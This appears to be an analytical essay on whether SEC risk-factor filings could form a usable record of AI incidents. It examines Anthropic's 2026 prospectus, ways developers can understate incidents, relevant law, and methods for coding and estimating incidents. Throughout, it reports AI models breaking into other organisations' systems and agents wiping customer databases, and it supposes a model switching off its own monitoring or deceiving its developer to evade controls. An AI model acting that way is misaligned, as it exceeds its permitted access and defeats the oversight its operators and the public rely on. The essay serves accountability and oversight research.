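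Some comparisons are possible before 2027. Around the start of June 2026, about two months before it disclosed the first break-ins, Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement. Under the SEC's condition, the company had to publish its earlier drafts before marketing the shares, so they should now be on EDGAR with the October version. Comparing them would show which AI warnings Anthropic added or reworded over the summer, and would be unusually informative because we know which incidents came to light in between.

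Comparing the draft with the October version wouldn't show that an incident caused a particular change, because companies revise drafts for many reasons and SEC staff may have asked for more detail. But if the draft said that Anthropic's safeguards "may" fail and the October version said that they "have been" circumvented, the natural explanation would be that the lawyers had learned of something they could no longer describe as hypothetical. If "have been" was already in the draft, the phrase must refer to events before it, such as the 2025 hacking campaign.

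Readers can run a weaker version of the same test on SpaceX by comparing its prospectus with the 10-Qs it should have filed since it listed. Anthropic may have a longer gap between its prospectus and its first regular report. Mowshowitz expected it to add its third-quarter results to the prospectus before selling shares, in which case that first report would be the 10-K in March 2027. An incident in December 2026 might then not appear in a risk-factor section for more than three months.

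The first 10-Ks will show whether named events stay in the companies' filings. Anthropic could repeat its account of the four models, shorten it to a statement that its models "have gained" unauthorised access, or drop it because investors no longer care. If the SEC has adopted its proposed exemption for newly public companies by then, Anthropic and SpaceX could leave out the whole risk-factor section.

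## How can an AI developer understate its incidents, and what stops it?

An AI developer can understate its incidents without telling investors anything false. It can avoid looking for them, decide that the ones it finds are too small to matter, or describe them so broadly that nobody could recognise them. Lawsuits, outside evaluators and the developer's own staff can expose some of this. But lawsuits usually follow a leak, and evaluators need the company's permission.

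### What would a developer gain?

A developer has the most to gain from understating its incidents while it is selling shares. In November, Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). If a fuller account of its models' failures had lowered the price by 5%, Anthropic would have received about $4 billion less, and the existing shareholders who sold alongside it would have received about $100 million less.

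A developer may also want to protect its reputation with customers. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), talking openly about extinction had helped Anthropic stand out as the safety-conscious developer. But a company that benefits from warning about dangerous AI in general can still lose business when its own models break into other people's computers.

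Incidents can also lead to regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, covers a dispute over a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress about the break-ins by Claude models. Anthropic wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the letter in a list of criticisms of the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied and, by Mowshowitz's account, agreed that the letter was one of several things Anthropic could have handled better. Anthropic may have believed its explanation at the time, but it chose the one least likely to make Congress want new rules for AI models.

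Lawsuits give a developer a reason to say less, both in its filings and elsewhere. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) concluded in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* that managers, on average, delay bad news. They reasoned that if managers release good news early and hold back bad news, share prices should move more when they announce bad news than when they announce good news. They found this pattern in dividend changes and in managers' earnings forecasts. The evidence is indirect, because investors might react more strongly to bad news for other reasons. The conclusion is compatible with Skinner's finding that some companies warn early, since most of the companies he studied with very bad earnings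 news didn't.

### How can it say less without lying?

Suppose a developer sells businesses a coding agent, and in one quarter the agent wipes customers' databases 40 times. Thirty customers restore their data from backups the same day. Ten lose data permanently, and the developer pays them an average of $300,000 each.

The developer might never learn that its agent was responsible. If support staff close the 40 complaints as user error without reading the agent's logs, the managers who write the 10-K have nothing to disclose. Item 105 requires a company to describe material risks, but not to search its logs for accidents. Public companies do have to maintain procedures for getting important information to the executives who sign their filings, and a court can treat deliberate ignorance as recklessness. But a company that never thought to look is fairly safe legally. Anthropic found its first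 three break-ins because it chose to review its old test runs. Without that review, it could truthfully have told investors that it knew of none.

Even if engineers read the logs, managers can decide that the incidents are immaterial. The $3 million in compensation is 0.0002% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. Managers can also choose whether to assess the incidents as 40 small support problems or as one agent that keeps destroying data. None of the 40 would worry an investor on its own. The SEC staff's advice to consider small errors together should discourage managers from assessing them separately, but the managers have to notice the pattern first.

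The developer could instead disclose the problem in general terms: "Our agents have taken actions that customers did not intend." This is true, and it avoids the trouble that Alphabet and Facebook got into by writing that something "could" happen when it already had. But readers can't tell from it how serious the actions were, because it would also be true if an agent had once given a file the wrong name.

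Readers may miss a specific account of an incident if the developer surrounds it with enough other warnings. Anthropic's risk factors are 69,800 words long and take almost five hours to read at 240 words a minute. A 100-word description of the wiped databases would make up about 0.14% of them. Mowshowitz, who read the relevant parts, calls these filings mostly repetitious boilerplate but says readers still have to pay attention because some parts matter. Courts sometimes treat a fact as undisclosed if a company has scattered or buried it. Burying a fact also hides it better from investors than from researchers, who can search the text for every mention of "database".

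Finally, the developer could leave the subject out altogether.

### When is silence lawful?

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) is the main authority on this. Macquarie owned a subsidiary that stored liquids in bulk, including a heavy fuel oil that was typically about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the heavy fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell 41%.

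Moab Partners, an investor, argued that Macquarie should have disclosed the threat earlier. Item 303 of Regulation S-K requires companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to materially affect their sales or income. An appeals court held that breaking Item 303 was enough to support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers false and misleading statements.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It distinguished a half-truth, in which a company says something but leaves out a fact investors need to understand it, from a pure omission, in which the company says nothing on the subject. Rule 10b-5(b) covers omissions that make "statements made" misleading, so a pure omission does not violate it. The Court contrasted this rule with Section 11, which prohibits registration statements that omit a material fact "required to be stated therein". Moab objected that companies would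 get broad immunity for leaving out what Congress and the SEC require. The Court replied that investors can still sue over half-truths and that the SEC can still enforce its own rules.

The ruling was about Item 303, but its reasoning should apply equally to Item 105. The table shows how that reasoning would apply to a hypothetical developer whose model has switched off its own monitoring four times.

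| What the developer files | Shareholders' position |
|---|---|
| A 10-K that doesn't mention monitoring | No claim under Rule 10b-5(b), although the SEC could act if Item 105 required a warning |
| A 10-K warning that monitoring "could" fail | A possible claim under Rule 10b-5(b), if the warning misled investors and the developer acted knowingly or recklessly |
| A registration statement that doesn't mention monitoring | A possible claim under Section 11, if the SEC's rules required the developer to disclose the fact |

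The developer may therefore be at less risk of a shareholder lawsuit if it says nothing in its 10-K than if it gives a vague warning. An incident record needs the opposite incentive, because even a vague warning helps readers know where to look.

In practice, an AI developer would find it hard to say nothing. It publishes safety reports, its executives give interviews, and its 10-K has to describe its products. If it says anywhere that it monitors its models closely, shareholders can argue that the four failures made that statement misleading. The Court also didn't decide how closely an omitted fact must relate to a statement before the statement becomes a half-truth. A developer that talks a lot about safety therefore takes a greater legal risk by omitting incidents than one that rarely mentions it, which may give developers that say little about safety another reason not to say more.

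### Why might the first prospectus be the fullest account?

A developer faces its strictest legal duties when it first sells shares, because Section 11 applies and the safe harbour doesn't.

Section 11 also makes the company's directors and the banks that sell the shares liable, but they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated the company reasonably. The banks, which included Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley in Anthropic's offering, therefore have their own reason to ask a developer's engineers what has gone wrong. The SEC doesn't investigate the company for them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

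The potential damages are also large. Section 11 caps them at the shares' public offering price. Anthropic and its selling shareholders offered 980 million shares at $83, so the theoretical maximum is about $81 billion, excluding any extra shares the banks bought. Real settlements are far smaller, but the maximum gives lawyers a reason to include any incident they are unsure about.

Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it became effective, which for Anthropic was 18 November, so the company had to keep updating it after the first public version in October. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended version included the third-quarter results and new text on AI safety.

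Most of this pressure is gone by the time the company writes its first 10-K, unless it plans to sell more shares. No bank has to investigate the company, the safe harbour becomes available, and shareholders have to rely on Rule 10b-5 instead of Section 11. A developer could therefore name four incidents in its prospectus and one in its next annual report without becoming any safer. Anyone comparing the counts should treat the switch from prospectus to annual report as a break in the series.

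A company might keep its prospectus wording in later annual filings because reusing text is easier than rewriting it, as most companies' 10-Ks suggest. That would keep descriptions of old incidents in the filings, but it wouldn't give the company a reason to describe new ones in as much detail.

### Why can the safer company look worse?

An incident has to pass three stages before a reader can find it in a filing. The company has to know about it, judge it material, and describe it specifically enough for the reader to recognise it. The expected number of recorded incidents is therefore:

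recorded incidents = true incidents × share known × share of those judged material × share of those stated specifically

The table uses invented figures for two developers whose models do the same amount of work. Firm A searches its logs carefully and reports generously. Firm B has three times as many incidents but searches less carefully and reports less.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 300 |
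| Share known to the company | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Known incidents | 90 | 120 |
| Share judged material | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Incidents judged material | 27 | 12 |
| Share stated specifically | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Recorded incidents | 18.9 | 3.6 |

Firm A is three times safer than Firm B but looks about five times worse (18.9 / 3.6 = 5.25). At each stage, Firm B's share is between a third and a half of Firm A's. None of Firm B's choices has to be extreme, because the differences multiply to a factor of almost 16.

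Better detection alone wouldn't correct the ranking. If Firm B found 90% of its incidents, as Firm A does, it would still record only 300 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 8.1. A rule requiring both firms to report every incident they knew about would correct the ranking, because Firm B would report 120 incidents and Firm A 90. But Firm B would appear to have only a third more incidents than Firm A, when it actually has three times as many.

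The same problem affects comparisons over time. Suppose Firm B cuts its incidents from 300 to 200 the next year and doubles the share it detects to 80%. If it reports as before, it now records 200 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 4.8 incidents, a third more than the year before, even though it had a third fewer incidents. Managers who expected investors to compare the recorded numbers without adjusting for detection would have a reason not to pay for better monitoring.

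The example assumes that serious and minor incidents are equally likely to reach the filing. Amir, Levi and Livne concluded that companies withhold the worst cyberattacks. If AI developers do the same with their incidents, the record would understate Firm B's harm by even more than it understates the firm's number of incidents. But severe incidents are more likely to be material, so they could be more likely than minor ones to reach the filing when outsiders would soon notice the harm anyway.

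Nobody knows the real shares for any AI developer. A reader who had only the filings could calculate just the bottom row of the table.

### Did Anthropic play down the danger in its prospectus?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the risks "quite a lot". He complains that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most problems of aligning its models as ordinary ones. He thinks it wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He also thinks it understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would make sense if it was trying to reassure investors.

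Public statements by Anthropic's staff offer one way to test this. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and accused both the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly. State of AI reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%, and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said the risk from current models was low.

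State of AI predicted that the prospectus would present these fears as business risks such as regulation, liability and damage to Anthropic's reputation. This was only partly right, because Anthropic did tell investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan reports that it acknowledged this concern existed "within our organization". But press accounts of the filing don't mention any probability like Hubinger's.

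Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects that the prospectus presents harms such as job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. He has compiled a register of 103 AI risks with Oxfam, and he looked for them in the filing. He found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and didn't mention the loss of human skills. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harms to everyone else.

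Chakravorti's examples include a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through relying on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing text. None of these cases involved Anthropic's models, so they don't show that Anthropic hid anything. They show that Item 105 covers less than the public might ask about. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. Chakravorti's argument for a second document is therefore stronger than it would be for an ordinary company.

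Mills, by contrast, calls the filing "unusually candid" and writes that no other company in modern history has gone to such existential extremes in a prospectus. Anthropic conceded that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. An investor could cite that sentence against the company after almost any serious accident.

Mills also compares the length of several technology companies' risk factors. Anthropic's are about four and a half times as long as those Facebook (now Meta) published when it went public. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words without warning about the end of humanity, so such warnings aren't necessary for a very long section.

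Mowshowitz and Mills could both be right, because he compares the prospectus with how dangerous he and some of Anthropic's staff think AI is, while she compares it with other companies' prospectuses. Both mainly judge how Anthropic described the future. An incident record depends more on how Anthropic described the past, and a company can be frank about extinction while leaving out a recent accident. The account of the four models' break-ins is therefore better evidence of useful candour than any of the warnings about humanity. But it doesn't show what share of its known incidents Anthropic disclosed, because outsiders don't know the total.

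### Can lawsuits bring hidden incidents to light?

Shareholders who sue a company can get evidence from it through discovery, but the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 normally pauses discovery until the judge has ruled on the company's motion to dismiss. They therefore need good evidence from other sources before they can request the company's own.

Rhode Island had such evidence against Alphabet because the *Wall Street Journal* had seen the internal memo about the Google+ bug. Without that leak, there would probably have been no suit. Most securities suits that survive dismissal settle before a trial can make more documents public, as this one did. Discovery is more useful for adding detail to a known incident than for finding an unknown one. It may still deter understatement, since managers who know that a court could read their emails have a reason to be careful about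 calling an incident immaterial.

A former employee's lawsuit can also give access to internal documents. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Devin Kim sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June, three days before SpaceX's planned share offering. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leading position. He alleges that he repeatedly complained that the company was neglecting safety in developing Grok, and that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on the subject to company leaders. Kim says that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba disregarded this.

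xAI and SpaceX didn't immediately respond to requests for comment on the suit, and no court has ruled on whether Kim's account is true. Kim now leads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers he says he raised. That gives him relevant expertise, but also an interest in the outcome beyond the damages.

In October Kim testified to the New York City Council that he had warned xAI that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that a SpaceX government-relations manager, asked about the firing at the same hearing, said she didn't know about it. Council Speaker Julie Menin told reporters that she didn't believe this. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) reports that SpaceX had missed an earlier hearing and came to this one after the council subpoenaed it.

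Kim describes a hazard rather than an incident, because he hasn't publicly identified anyone who used Grok to build a weapon. If the suit reaches discovery, xAI's test results might show how serious the hazard was, unless the parties settle or the judge keeps the documents confidential. SpaceX's investors bought shares within days of the filing, so they had little time to consider the allegations.

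### Does the law protect employees who report incidents?

US securities law protects some whistleblowers, but mainly when they report that a company has misled investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars public companies from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is securities fraud or a breach of SEC rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report such violations to the SEC. If their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC can pay them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects.

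An engineer who says "our agent wiped 40 databases and our 10-K implies that it never has" has a good chance of protection under these laws, but may have none if the complaint is only that the agent is dangerous. The engineer would therefore need to know some securities law, or find a lawyer, before wording the complaint.

A California law for AI developers, in effect since January 2026, protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, so the wiped databases wouldn't qualify. Kim lost his job before this law took effect and before SpaceX owned xAI, and his suit relies on California law on retaliation and wrongful dismissal.

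### What can outside evaluators and staff add?

Outside evaluators can help a developer find more of its incidents. Anthropic, for example, found the January break-in through work it did for METR. Evaluators can also check a developer's reasoning. Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the methods in an Anthropic risk report but agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was low. However, an evaluator sees only what the developer lets it see and relies on the developer's staff to explain that material.

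OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety team shows how fragile this arrangement can be. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate how its models broke into Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

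Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which he says was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about monitoring to the press. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what outside evaluators could see.

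OpenAI disputes this. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and didn't link the firings to METR or Hugging Face. A developer needs rules on what staff may share, since details of its models' weaknesses could help attackers. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the three did, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

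The dismissals didn't suppress METR's report, which was already public, but they could affect later investigations, even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may tell an evaluator less than the rules allow. Outsiders would then learn about a smaller share of incidents without any change in OpenAI's policies.

Staff can also speak publicly, as Coxon and Hubinger did. Hubinger still worked at the company and spoke seven weeks before the prospectus appeared, which gave investors a statement to compare with it. But both spoke mainly about future systems. Describing an undisclosed incident would be riskier, because it would probably mean revealing confidential information. Many employees of a newly listed developer also own its shares, so they would lose money if the news were bad enough to matter to investors.

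## How could a usable incident record be built from the filings?

A researcher could build an incident record by extracting the few sentences in risk factors that describe actual events and checking each against outside evidence. Most of the necessary software exists. The record would miss many incidents, so researchers would have to use it together with other incident lists.

### From filing to row

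The work has six steps:

1. Collect the risk factors of every company for every year: Item 1A of each 10-K, any updates in 10-Qs, and the registration statements of companies that have recently gone public.
2. Match each paragraph with the most similar paragraph in the company's previous filing. Companies reorder their warnings, so the software should search the whole section for a match.
3. Mark what the company added, reworded or deleted.
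4. Code each sentence about AI as a possible harm, a harm that has occurred, or a named event.
5. Look for each named event in sources outside the filings, such as company blogs, newspapers, court records and regulators' findings.
6. Give each event one row, however many filings mention it.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues have released a free web tool for the first step. It searches filings by company, year, section and keyword, and exports the matching sentences to a spreadsheet. A search for incidents should also include terms such as "self-driving" and "algorithm". The marked-up extracts that Greaves published cover the second and third steps for the S&P 500, but only for one pair of years.

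Comparing paragraphs works better than comparing whole sections, because a small deletion, like the one in the invented scheduling company's filing, hardly changes a whole section's similarity score.

The fourth step needs written rules. A sentence should count as a named event only if a reader could match it to exactly one event, which usually requires the system's name plus a date, a place or a victim. Anthropic's admission that people have got past its safeguards would count as a harm that has occurred, but its sentence about its models' weapons-related abilities would count only as a possible harm. Coders should also record whose system failed, because companies often warn about other companies' accidents.

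Here is a filled-in row for the hacking campaign that Anthropic described in its prospectus, based on ABC News' account of the filing and Anthropic's 2025 report.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company and system | Anthropic, Claude Code |
| Date of event | Detected in September 2025 |
| What happened | A Chinese state-sponsored group used the tool to try to infiltrate about 30 organisations |
| Harm | A small number of the break-ins succeeded |
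| First filing to name it | Form S-1, 26 October 2026 |
| Code | Named event |
| Outside evidence | Anthropic's public report, November 2025 |
| Delay between first publication and filing | About 11 months |
| Last filing to name it | Form S-1 (update after the first 10-K, due by March 2027) |

The last field would let researchers measure how long companies keep naming an event, which none of the studies of persistence measured. The break-ins by four Claude models would take four rows, even if the prospectus covers them in one passage. If Microsoft's 10-K mentioned an accident involving an OpenAI model, and OpenAI later described it in a prospectus, both passages would go in the same row.

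### How reliable would the coding be?

People could do this coding without a language model. At 2.7 sentences per company, the reports for 2024 contain about 19,000 sentences on AI risk. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 160 hours. A model would still be useful for covering two decades of filings, or recoding everything if the rules change.

Human coders disagree too, and raw agreement rates can understate how much. The two researchers who labelled AI sentences for Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues agreed on 95.5% of the labels for reputational risk and 90% of those for legal risk. But few sentences concerned reputation, so two people applying that label at random, as rarely as the researchers did, would have agreed about 82% of the time. For legal risk the figure is about 50%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 for reputation and 0.80 for legal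 risk, so reputation had the slightly lower score despite its higher raw agreement. Named events are probably rarer still, so anyone who codes them should report kappa as well as the raw percentage.

Rare events are also hard for language models to pick out. Suppose that 190 of the 19,000 sentences name an event, and that a model catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag about 180 real events and 376 false ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. A person could read all 556 flagged sentences in under five hours and remove the false ones. The ten or so events the model missed would be harder to find. A random check of 1,000 unflagged sentences would turn up one of them only about half the time, so checkers would do better to focus on sentences that contain dates, numbers or past-tense verbs.

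False alarms could also create a trend where there is none. Mentions of AI risk grew by more than 950% between the reports for 2022 and those for 2024. If the number of sentences grew at the same rate, a model with a constant 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 36 false alarms for 2022 and 376 for 2024.

The best-known test of this problem is *Large Language Model Hacking*, a 2025 paper in which Baumann and colleagues had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science. Hypothesis tests based on even the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion about a third of the time. Models have improved since, and none of the tasks was labelling risk-factor sections, but counts from a model's labels still need a human-coded sample to correct them before they are published.

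### What do other records collect?

Two public lists already track AI incidents. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report to it, and its editors decide whether the report describes harm or near harm involving an AI system. The OECD's monitor uses software to find news articles about incidents and hazards. Both depend heavily on the press, and neither can make a company answer questions.

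California's SB 53, the AI law that took effect in January 2026, does require companies to report, but only "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify in late January.

These developers must report a "critical safety incident". An analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

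- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

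Only the last category can include a near miss. Late amendments narrowed some of the other categories to events that caused harm, and removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

The first big test of California's SB 53 came when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, likewise concludes that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

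New York's RAISE Act has a similar definition and a shorter deadline. The governor signed its final version in March 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026). Illinois enacted a comparable law in mid-2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* warns that the federal government may challenge or override some of these laws.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules requiring developers of the most capable general models and providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some medical software, to report "serious incidents". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights, but not near misses.

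| Record | What triggers an entry | Deadline | What the public can read | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC risk factors | A material risk, or a past event that the company would mislead investors by omitting | The next 10-K, or the next 10-Q for material changes | Everything | In force, though the SEC plans to shorten filings |
| AI Incident Database | Editors accept a report of harm or near harm | None | Everything | Voluntary |
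| OECD monitor | News coverage of an incident or hazard | None | Everything | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymised yearly summary | In force; first summary due 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymised yearly summary | Takes effect 1 January 2027; first summary due in 2028 |
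| EU AI Act, most capable general models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No individual reports | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | Usually 15 days at most, less for deaths and the gravest cases | No individual reports | High-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest |

The filings do best on permanence and worst on timeliness. Their gaps in coverage are almost the opposite of the state laws' gaps. SB 53 covers OpenAI, which files nothing with the SEC, but not the thousands of ordinary companies that use AI. In the invented example, a prescription tool gave nine patients ten times their dose. California would receive no report of this unless a frontier developer had made the model, and even then the harm would probably be too small to qualify. The press-based lists would include it only if a journalist found out. Once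 the EU's reporting duty starts, the EU would require a report if the tool counted as high-risk. A public company might have to mention the errors to investors if they threatened its business.

The state reports ought to be more specific than most risk factors. SB 53, as reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires each report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. LawAI still calls this "only the scantest of information". The yearly summary will be much less specific because it combines the incidents and omits the companies' names. Readers therefore can't use it to compare developers, even though the shared definition of an incident would have made the developers' reports easier to compare than risk factors.

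SB 53 also has a weaker check on truthfulness. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, whereas Alphabet paid $350 million to settle the suit over Google+. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York's law keeps individual reports from the public too, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

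Even an anonymous total could help check the filings. If California's summary included five critical incidents and only one appeared in public sources, readers would know that at least four had not been made public. They couldn't tell which developer was responsible, and some of the four might have happened at a private company with no filings.

### How can two lists show what both miss?

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. The same method works for incidents. Suppose the filings for one year name 40 AI events, a public database lists 60, and 12 appear in both. The filings caught 12 of the database's 60, or 20%. If they also caught 20% of all events, the total is 40 / 0.2, or 200:

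total = events in filings × events in database / events in both = 40 × 60 / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 different events (40 + 60 − 12), so about 112 would be missing from both. The estimated total of 200 is imprecise because chance has a large effect on an overlap of only 12, and a standard formula gives a range of roughly 120 to 265. Matching mistakes would also change the estimate. If a researcher overlooked three of the 12 matches because the filings described them vaguely, the estimated total would rise to 267 (40 × 60 / 9).

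The calculation assumes that an event in one list is no more likely than any other event to be in the other. This assumption fails because a well-publicized accident attracts both journalists and lawyers, so it will probably appear in both lists, while an obscure one may appear in neither.

An invented example with the same counts shows how large the error can be:

| | Actual events | In filings | In database | In both |
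|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicised events | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Obscure events | 400 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| All events | 440 | 40 | 60 | 12 |

The formula gives 40 × 60 / 12 = 200, less than half the true total of 440. Publicised events supply ten of the 12 matches, which makes the lists seem more complete than they are. Applied separately, the formula gives 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 publicised events and 20 × 40 / 2 = 400 obscure ones, which add up to the correct total. A researcher could therefore group events by how much press coverage they received, but the estimate for obscure events would depend on only two matches.

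Anthropic's prospectus would cause the most extreme form of the error. Press accounts of it describe only incidents that were already public. If every event in the filings is also in the database, the formula gives a total equal to the number of events in the database, as if the database had missed none.

The bias could also run the other way, because companies may leave a well-known event out of their filings if investors have already heard of it. That would make the overlap between the lists too small and the estimate too high. For AI developers, nobody knows which effect is stronger. The lists also provide little information about incidents that a developer keeps entirely to itself, because those have almost no chance of appearing in either.

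### The precedent from mining

Congress has already used financial reports to publicise accidents. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, public companies that own US mines must report injuries and safety citations in their 10-Ks and 10-Qs. They must also file a Form 8-K whenever they receive an "imminent danger order", which is issued for a particularly serious breach. Form 10-K has a numbered item for mine safety, so the heading appears even in the annual reports of companies without mines, such as Meta.

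Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines owned by these companies with mines whose owners didn't file with the SEC. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, reports that the study covered 151 SEC-registered owners. Once the duty applied, their mines had about 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection, relative to the other mines, and 13% fewer injuries. Labour productivity fell by 0.9%, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*

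The new rule put mine safety records where investors would see them, though the mining regulator had already been publishing the same records on its website. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order in an 8-K as well as on the website, mutual funds' ownership of its shares fell more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website. The median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse.

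This is the best evidence that a table in a financial report can make people safer. It isn't conclusive, because public and private mines could have changed for other reasons after 2010, when an explosion at a public company's mine killed 29 people. Mine operators also report their own injuries, so part of the 13% drop could be unreported injuries. But citations, which government inspectors issue, fell by a similar amount.

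Under the mining rule, companies repeated a record that a regulator had compiled through inspections and could check. No US regulator has such a record for AI. If companies filled in an AI table from their own logs, those that looked least carefully for incidents might appear safest.

### Which changes would help?

An AI incident table in Form 10-K would help most if reporting didn't depend on materiality. The mining rule requires an 8-K for an imminent danger order, whatever the company's size. An AI table could similarly count every event of a few defined kinds, such as a death, an injury needing hospital treatment, a permanent loss of customers' data, or a model entering someone else's system without permission. A $1.5 trillion company and a $2 billion company would then report the same accident in the same way.

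The table should also show how much the company searched for incidents. In July, Anthropic could have written "three break-ins in 141,000 test runs reviewed", which is much more useful than "three break-ins". Readers comparing companies like the invented Firm A and Firm B could then see that one had searched far fewer of its logs, and would know not to trust the raw counts.

A yearly table would be too slow to warn anyone about a spreading fault. The SEC could require a prompt report on Form 8-K, modelled on Item 1.05 for cyber incidents. If the new requirement used that item's materiality test, the largest companies would rarely have to report, so defined events would be a better trigger here too. The SEC could also require a company to file whenever it sends a serious incident report to California, New York or the EU, but give it time to fix any security flaw first. This would make some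 of those confidential reports public, so the states and the EU would probably have to agree.

Neither reform would have covered the first break-ins of summer 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private when they announced them. Meta and Google would have had to report theirs. A securities rule can't replace a law like SB 53 that applies to private developers, and a strict securities rule might give a developer another reason to stay private.

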